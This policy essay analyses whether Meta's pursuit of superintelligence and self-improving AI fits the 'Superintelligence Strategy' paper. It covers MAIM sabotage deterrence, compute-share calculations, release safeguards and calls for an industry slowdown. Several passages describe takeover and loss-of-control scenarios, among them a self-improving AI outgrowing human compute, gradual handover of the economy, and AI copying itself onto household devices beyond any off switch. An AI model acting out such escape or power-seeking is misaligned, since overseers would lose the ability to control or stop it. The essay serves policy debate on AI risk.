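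Zuckerberg's promise to release "some" open models is compatible with "Superintelligence Strategy" if Meta tests them properly first. Releasing superintelligence would conflict with the paper, because a system vastly better than people at nearly everything would also have expert-level skill in virology.

"Superintelligence Strategy" recommends guarding against theft by vetting staff, limiting who can reach a model's weights and defending against well-funded terrorists. It advises against trying to keep out the best government spies, because that would take years and force out many of the Chinese researchers on whom American companies depend. According to the paper, the public release of a weapons-capable model may be a far greater threat than a rival power stealing it. By that standard, Meta could do more harm by publishing such a model than by failing to stop Chinese spies from copying it.

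"Superintelligence Strategy" conflicts most directly with Meta on self-improving AI, which Zuckerberg presented as good news in his letter. AI that only helps Meta's researchers stays within the paper's limits, but a fast, fully automated programme does not. Wang still seems to agree on this point. In November 2026 he wrote that it is "hard to imagine" humanity controlling "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", according to Giella (2026), in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*.

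The product itself also poses a slower danger. "Superintelligence Strategy" describes a gradual loss of control in which AI systems start by writing emails and handling administration, then take over projects, departments and supply chains. Each step saves time or money, and people end up as "passengers in an autonomous economy" without anyone deciding to hand over authority. Wang's later vision of billions of personal agents doing business with billions of company agents is uncomfortably close to this scenario.

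The paper's remedy is to give agents legal duties to be loyal to their users, avoid self-dealing and disclose what users need to know. Each agent would also carry an identifier linking it to a person or company responsible for it. Meta could build Muse this way, although its planned fee on transactions would make the duty of loyalty harder to meet. Human brokers manage a similar conflict of interest by disclosing their fees and getting the client's consent, and Meta could at least do the same.

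### What the paper permits

"Superintelligence Strategy" does not call on companies to stop developing AI. Hendrycks and colleagues write that "voluntary industry pauses" cannot change the fact that governments want AI for military dominance. Meta can fairly infer that pausing alone would achieve little. But this does not mean that continuing is safe, and Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss attempts to keep governments out in the same sentence as industry pauses.

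"Superintelligence Strategy" proposes fairly light rules for companies. It opposes nationalisation and questions whether traditional licensing could keep up with the technology. Instead, it calls for the government to test models' safeguards and to presume a developer partly liable if someone uses its AI to cause great harm. Under those rules, Meta could go on building and selling very capable models.

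*Superintelligence Strategy* also calls for the United States to be competitive, and it expects a country's strength to depend partly on how well it adopts AI. An agent that millions of people use would help. But the chapter on competitiveness is about chips, drones, law and political stability, and the conclusion seeks to shift attention away from "winning the race to superintelligence". Mazarr goes further than the paper does when he summarises competitiveness, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, as making sure that others don't get to superintelligence first, which would make Meta's project almost a patriotic duty.

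The passage of "Superintelligence Strategy" most useful to Meta calls for governments to cooperate so that nobody sabotages data centres that "merely run consumer-facing AI services". Muse as it exists now clearly fits that description. But a recursion consists largely of running many copies of a finished model, which is also how a company serves an agent to the public, so satellite images can't distinguish the two. The paper proposes inspections, possibly by AI systems that report whether a site is following the rules without revealing its code. Meta could therefore rely on the exemption only if it and Washington let a rival government check what its machines were doing.

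Wang and his co-authors share some of Zuckerberg's hopes for individuals. To stop automation from concentrating power, they suggest giving each citizen a key to a portion of compute that only that person can activate or lease to others. This is similar in aim to personal superintelligence, but it would give individuals more control. Meta would keep control of its compute, whereas citizens with keys could withhold their share, much as workers can withhold their labour.

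### Whether the threat of sabotage is credible

MAIM limits Meta only if governments would carry out the threat, or if Washington believes they would. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) doubted that they would in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary for the research organisation RAND. As Mazarr later restated their case, neither the US nor China could hit hundreds of the other's AI sites without nuclear weapons, and there is no obvious point at which to strike. Each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity, and a mistake could start a war. The three also argued that a country loses its AI programme whether it stops voluntarily or is attacked, so the threat gives it little reason to stop.

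Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a rival could use a cyberattack to disrupt the one project that matters, without destroying a whole industry, and that security at most AI labs is "remarkably lax". They regard fully autonomous AI research as a usable red line, and add that deterrence can work without a precise one. For example, American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. They also argue that MAIM could push developers towards less risky methods even if it failed to prevent superintelligence.

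"Superintelligence Strategy" is probably right that sabotage is feasible, at least to cause delay. The argument that stopping is as bad as being attacked is also weaker for Meta than for a state. Meta could give up automated research and still use its data centres to run Muse and its social networks, while in an attack it might lose the data centres as well.

The critics have the stronger argument about red lines. Automation increases gradually, as Anthropic's own figures show. A vague red line may make a government cautious, but a company can't tell from it how much it can automate before a foreign intelligence service decides to act. In early 2026 Mazarr saw little sign that Washington or Beijing was thinking in MAIM's terms, which suggests that the threat had not yet restrained anyone much.

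The dispute also leaves Meta with contradictory advice about protecting its data centres. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want to make the AI industry more resilient so that the US can deter conflict without disrupting its own progress. Mazarr likewise recommends dispersing, hiding and defending AI facilities, but Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a rival could see heavy fortification as a drastic escalation.

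If the RAND critics are right, Meta has less to fear from foreign governments, but the other conflicts remain. A pathogen designed with an open model would be just as deadly, and a fast recursion would be just as hard to control. Without a credible threat of sabotage, more would depend on domestic regulation and voluntary restraint by companies like Meta.

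## How Wang answers the danger his paper describes

Press accounts of Wang's November 2026 essay, and of his replies to its critics, don't mention "Superintelligence Strategy" or show him explaining how the paper fits with his job at Meta. He may have discussed it elsewhere since joining the company. Readers have to piece together his answer from what he now says about losing control of AI and from the precautions he and Zuckerberg cite.

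### The argument of the November essay

Wang claims that it is "hard to imagine" humanity controlling "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", and "equally hard" to imagine controlling superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field". Giella also quotes the second claim.

The claim about self-improvement repeats his paper's warning about a "full-throttle" recursion. But the phrase "fully unconstrained" still allows Wang to do a lot. A company that reviews some of its AI's work, or limits the chips it can use, could reasonably say that the warning doesn't apply to that company.

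His claim about a vastly more capable AI has no such qualification. It applies however slowly and carefully people build the system. If Wang is right, supervising the research is not enough, and developers also have to stop before AI becomes that capable. It would be hard to say where to stop, since nobody has a scale on which an AI could be a thousand times smarter than a person. The claim is also hard to reconcile with Meta's plan to give superintelligence to billions of people, unless Meta means something much weaker by the word.

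Wang then criticises his own industry. He says it is "lazy thinking" to believe that artificial superintelligence is inevitable and that the only problem is building it safely. "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI," he writes. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* that Wang believes technology can give everyone more agency, but that the whole industry will probably have to leave its "default path" to achieve this. Kanchwala points out that Wang doesn't say whether Meta is on that path.

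Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Being Against Handoverism* that most leaders of AI companies know a handover is unwanted but have no better plan. He considers the other proposals either worse or too unstable to last, and the only exception he knows of is not building superintelligence. Wang could reply that people might stop at very capable AI that they can still check and switch off. But that would also mean not building superintelligence in the strict sense, so Wang's warning, taken literally, puts him closer to Mowshowitz than to Meta's slogan.

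### The reaction and Wang's reply

The essay had more than 8 million views in its first half day, according to a Next Web count cited by Lichtenberg. Jon Favreau, Barack Obama's former chief speechwriter, called it madness, with an expletive, and wanted elected officials to stop the labs from "handing over control of humanity to superintelligent machines". The conservative commentator Megyn Kelly listed similar warnings from other labs and asked how many more it would take to get an "all-hands-on-deck reaction". Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman from Arizona, asked a similar question and wanted Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. She already supported a bill to limit its development.

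Wang replied to Favreau that "this path is not inevitable" and that "leaders and leadership matter more than ever". He said he was proud of the safety work he and Zuckerberg had done. He also said that Meta was investing more in safety every day and had "rigorous processes" to make each step safe. As evidence, he pointed to the delayed launch of Muse and to Zuckerberg's call for labs to spend most of their compute on serving people.

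Favreau asked what governments should do, and Wang replied mostly with what Meta's executives had done. In his paper, he addressed governments and rejected a voluntary moratorium. Voluntary precautions may still be worth having, and Wang could support laws as well, but by the standard of his own paper such precautions are not enough. Readers also can't judge the "rigorous processes" from his reply, because he doesn't say which abilities Meta tests for or what result would make it stop.

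### Precautions before release

Zuckerberg (2026) wrote in a post on X on 15 September that Meta had held Muse back for several months to work on safety and security, without first calling on everyone else to do the same. The delay was a sacrifice in a crowded market, where OpenAI had a rival product, Dots, by the end of September.

However, when Wang told Senra about the work before the launch, he stressed making Muse a dependable assistant. Reliability and safety overlap in an agent that reads your email and spends your money, but companies also delay products simply because they don't work yet. Neither man says how much of the time Meta spent on reliability and how much on safety.

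The delay also did not limit research. Recursive self-improvement would happen inside a company, using models it might never sell. Meta's researchers could keep automating their own work while the public waited for Muse.

Meta also kept the weights of its early Muse models closed, which may be another sign of caution. Griffin and Wagner (2026) note in *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI* that this was a change for a company that had long promoted open models. But in Meta's August essay, Zuckerberg writes that the company will "resume" open releases now that MSL is "up and running". This suggests that the closure had more to do with a reorganisation than with a safety review.

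By then Meta was promising to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks (Heath 2026, *Zuckerberg on his pro-AI manifesto*). It is a coding model, and writing code is one of the parts of AI research that AI already does well. Anyone with enough chips could use it to speed up their own research, whatever limits Meta observed. One more open model may not make much difference when other capable ones are available. But open release fits poorly with Zuckerberg's approach to biological risk, which is for labs to keep reducing the danger and change strategy if harmful examples emerge. That approach works only while a model stays on Meta's own servers.

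Meta's board offers a more promising check. Heath reports that a new committee of independent directors approves Meta's release criteria and can audit whether each release meets them. The committee's main weakness, as Heath points out, is that Zuckerberg's special voting shares effectively let him decide who sits on the board. Heath's test is whether the committee can stop a release when commercial pressure is highest.

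The committee rules on releases, so even if it were completely independent, it would have the wrong powers for the danger Wang describes. Zuckerberg writes that "the most dangerous scenario" is one in which leading labs train powerful models and keep them for themselves. A model that Meta uses only for research fits that description, and the committee has no stated power over it. Meta could fix this by extending the directors' authority to internal use.

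Outside evaluators could also help here. Zuckerberg says MSL already uses them "in several areas", but he doesn't say whether they can examine its internal research. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", according to Giella. Meta has more reason than most to match that promise, because it is asking outsiders to trust its commitment about how it uses its own machines.

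### Spending most compute on people

That commitment is Meta's only precaution aimed directly at recursive self-improvement. In the August essay, Zuckerberg argues that once AI can improve itself, a lab will fall behind unless it lets its AI direct "a substantial amount" of compute towards self-improvement. But he also sees this as dangerous, because the 100-fold efficiency gain he imagines could let a system with a fraction of the world's compute have more effective compute than everyone else combined.

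Wang proposes that Meta, other labs and cloud companies together build enough compute to stay competitive in self-improvement while giving the "significant majority" of it to people's own goals. Heath calls this "less a plan to stop the race than a proposal to outbuild it". In September Zuckerberg wrote that Meta had made the commitment, and by November Wang was calling people's share the "vast majority".

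Zuckerberg doesn't apply his 100-fold figure to his own proposal, so the calculation here is this report's, not Meta's. Suppose self-improvement runs on 2% of all compute and the AI keeps the whole efficiency gain to itself. Its 2% then does twice as much work as all the world's compute did before, while the other 98% does the same work as before. The AI therefore has about two-thirds of effective capacity, although people have nearly all the chips. To keep even half, people would have to hold the AI below 1% of compute, which is too little to call "a substantial amount".

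People's share of effective capacity depends on how much of the efficiency gain reaches everyone else. The table gives that share when the self-improving AI is 100 times more efficient than before.

| Efficiency gain that reaches people's agents | Self-improvement uses 2% of compute | Self-improvement uses 20% of compute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 4% |
| 10-fold | 83% | 29% |
| 100-fold | 98% | 80% |

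An 80% share for people would presumably count as a significant majority, but even then their agents need a 25-fold gain to reach half of effective capacity. The proposal works only if labs share most of the discoveries made through self-improvement, or limit how far self-improvement gets ahead.

Meta would have a good reason to share, since a more efficient model costs less to run and Meta hopes to serve Muse to billions of people. But it would need time to test each new model before releasing it, which puts the two precautions Wang cites in conflict. A longer safety delay makes a safe release more likely, but it also leaves people with older agents while the AI inside the lab moves ahead. Meta could avoid this by slowing self-improvement until the tested gains had reached its users. That would be much closer to what Wang's paper recommends, but Meta would lose some of the competitiveness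 that Zuckerberg wants to protect.

Effective compute is a crude measure of power. A research AI with no access to outside networks might do less than its share of compute suggests. But a billion agents booking flights and buying tea are not much of a counterweight to one system working towards a single aim, even if together they use more compute.

A percentage also doesn't show how fast the research goes. Two percent of Meta's planned infrastructure spending this year could be as much as $2.9 billion. If the total keeps growing, a small share could pay for a very fast recursion, which is the danger Wang's paper emphasises. Outsiders can't check the share unless Meta publishes it and lets someone inspect the machines.

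### Where Wang and Zuckerberg differ

Wang presents Zuckerberg as an example of good leadership, and the two have not disagreed in public over the essay, but their arguments differ considerably. Zuckerberg claims that a lab must pursue self-improvement or fall behind, which is close to the fatalism that Wang calls lazy. In August Zuckerberg was also surprised to find the discussion among AI developers "so filled with doom", and Wang, his chief AI officer, added to that discussion three months later.

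Wang and Zuckerberg differ most over AI that people don't direct. Zuckerberg writes that an AI engaged in recursive self-improvement is "by definition" advancing its own goals, and that this is "not inherently harmful by itself" if the balance of power favours people. He concedes more than he needs to, because an AI could do all the research while people still set its goals. His condition also fails in the case he worries about, where the AI turns a small share of compute into most of the world's effective capacity. Wang sees the danger as losing control of the process, whatever the balance of power was at the start.

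Zuckerberg does want labs to watch a self-improving AI's objectives carefully and to "coordinate and adjust" if they see signs of harm. This assumes that they could still stop it, but noticing the harm would not be enough if the AI had started to copy itself. According to Forlini (2026), in *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier*, Anthropic suggested in October that AI models could start to do so "within months", most likely onto household devices such as smart ovens and televisions that have no central off switch.

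The popularity of personal agents, which Zuckerberg treats as proof of alignment, would also reveal little about the AI doing Meta's research. The public would not use that AI, so its faults could go unnoticed even if Muse behaved perfectly.

Wang and Zuckerberg also weigh delay differently. Wang cites the months Meta held back Muse as evidence of responsibility, whereas Zuckerberg warns that any policy slowing American model releases "even by a month" could put American leadership at risk. Zuckerberg allows that more time may be worthwhile when American labs are well ahead, and he mainly opposes a fixed review period that the government imposes on every model. Meta chose its own delay, so he isn't contradicting himself. But Muse still reached the top of the App Store after the delay. One app's success doesn't settle what would happen in a contest with China, but it is a reason to doubt that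 a month matters so much.

### The calls to slow down

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked the industry to "pace" the development of frontier AI. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed by that night, according to Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*. Zuckerberg had not, and Yank-Jacobs (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg’s race to the bottom*, argues that his absence matters more now that Meta has capable models, because a rival that puts speed ahead of safeguards can force more careful companies to follow. Yank-Jacobs reports that Zuckerberg did write the safety statement that lab chiefs signed at the White House that month, but calls it toothless, though President Trump called it "morally binding".

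Zuckerberg's post of 15 September is Meta's best answer. He argues that every lab can already move at the pace it needs to train its models safely, without waiting for an agreement. Labs have strong reasons to be careful, he says, because people won't use agents that ignore their wishes and companies face heavy liability if their models cause harm. He then lists what Meta has done on its own, including the Muse delay, the evaluators and the compute commitment, and says other labs can do the same.

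This argument has some merit. A company that believes it should slow down can start with its own work, and Meta gave something up by delaying, which it would not have done by just signing. But the incentives Wang describes work best for faults that customers notice and courts can remedy. They are much weaker for a research system that customers never see, and liability would be of little use after a permanent loss of control.

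In a Financial Times interview when Meta released Muse Wonder in October, Zuckerberg again rejected a coordinated slowdown. Forlini compares a slowdown to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link, so one without Meta might be no slowdown at all. That overstates Meta's importance while it is behind, because the leaders could slow down for a while without losing their place. The comparison becomes more accurate as Meta catches up, which it has already done in some areas. Forlini reports that the independent tester Vals ranked Muse Wonder first on cybersecurity tasks, one of the abilities that Wang, in his paper, most wanted to keep from attackers.

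Zuckerberg's answer is also awkward for Wang. If each lab can keep people safe by acting alone, the industry doesn't need to change course together. Wang wrote in November that it probably does need to, and Meta is the only company he is in a position to persuade.
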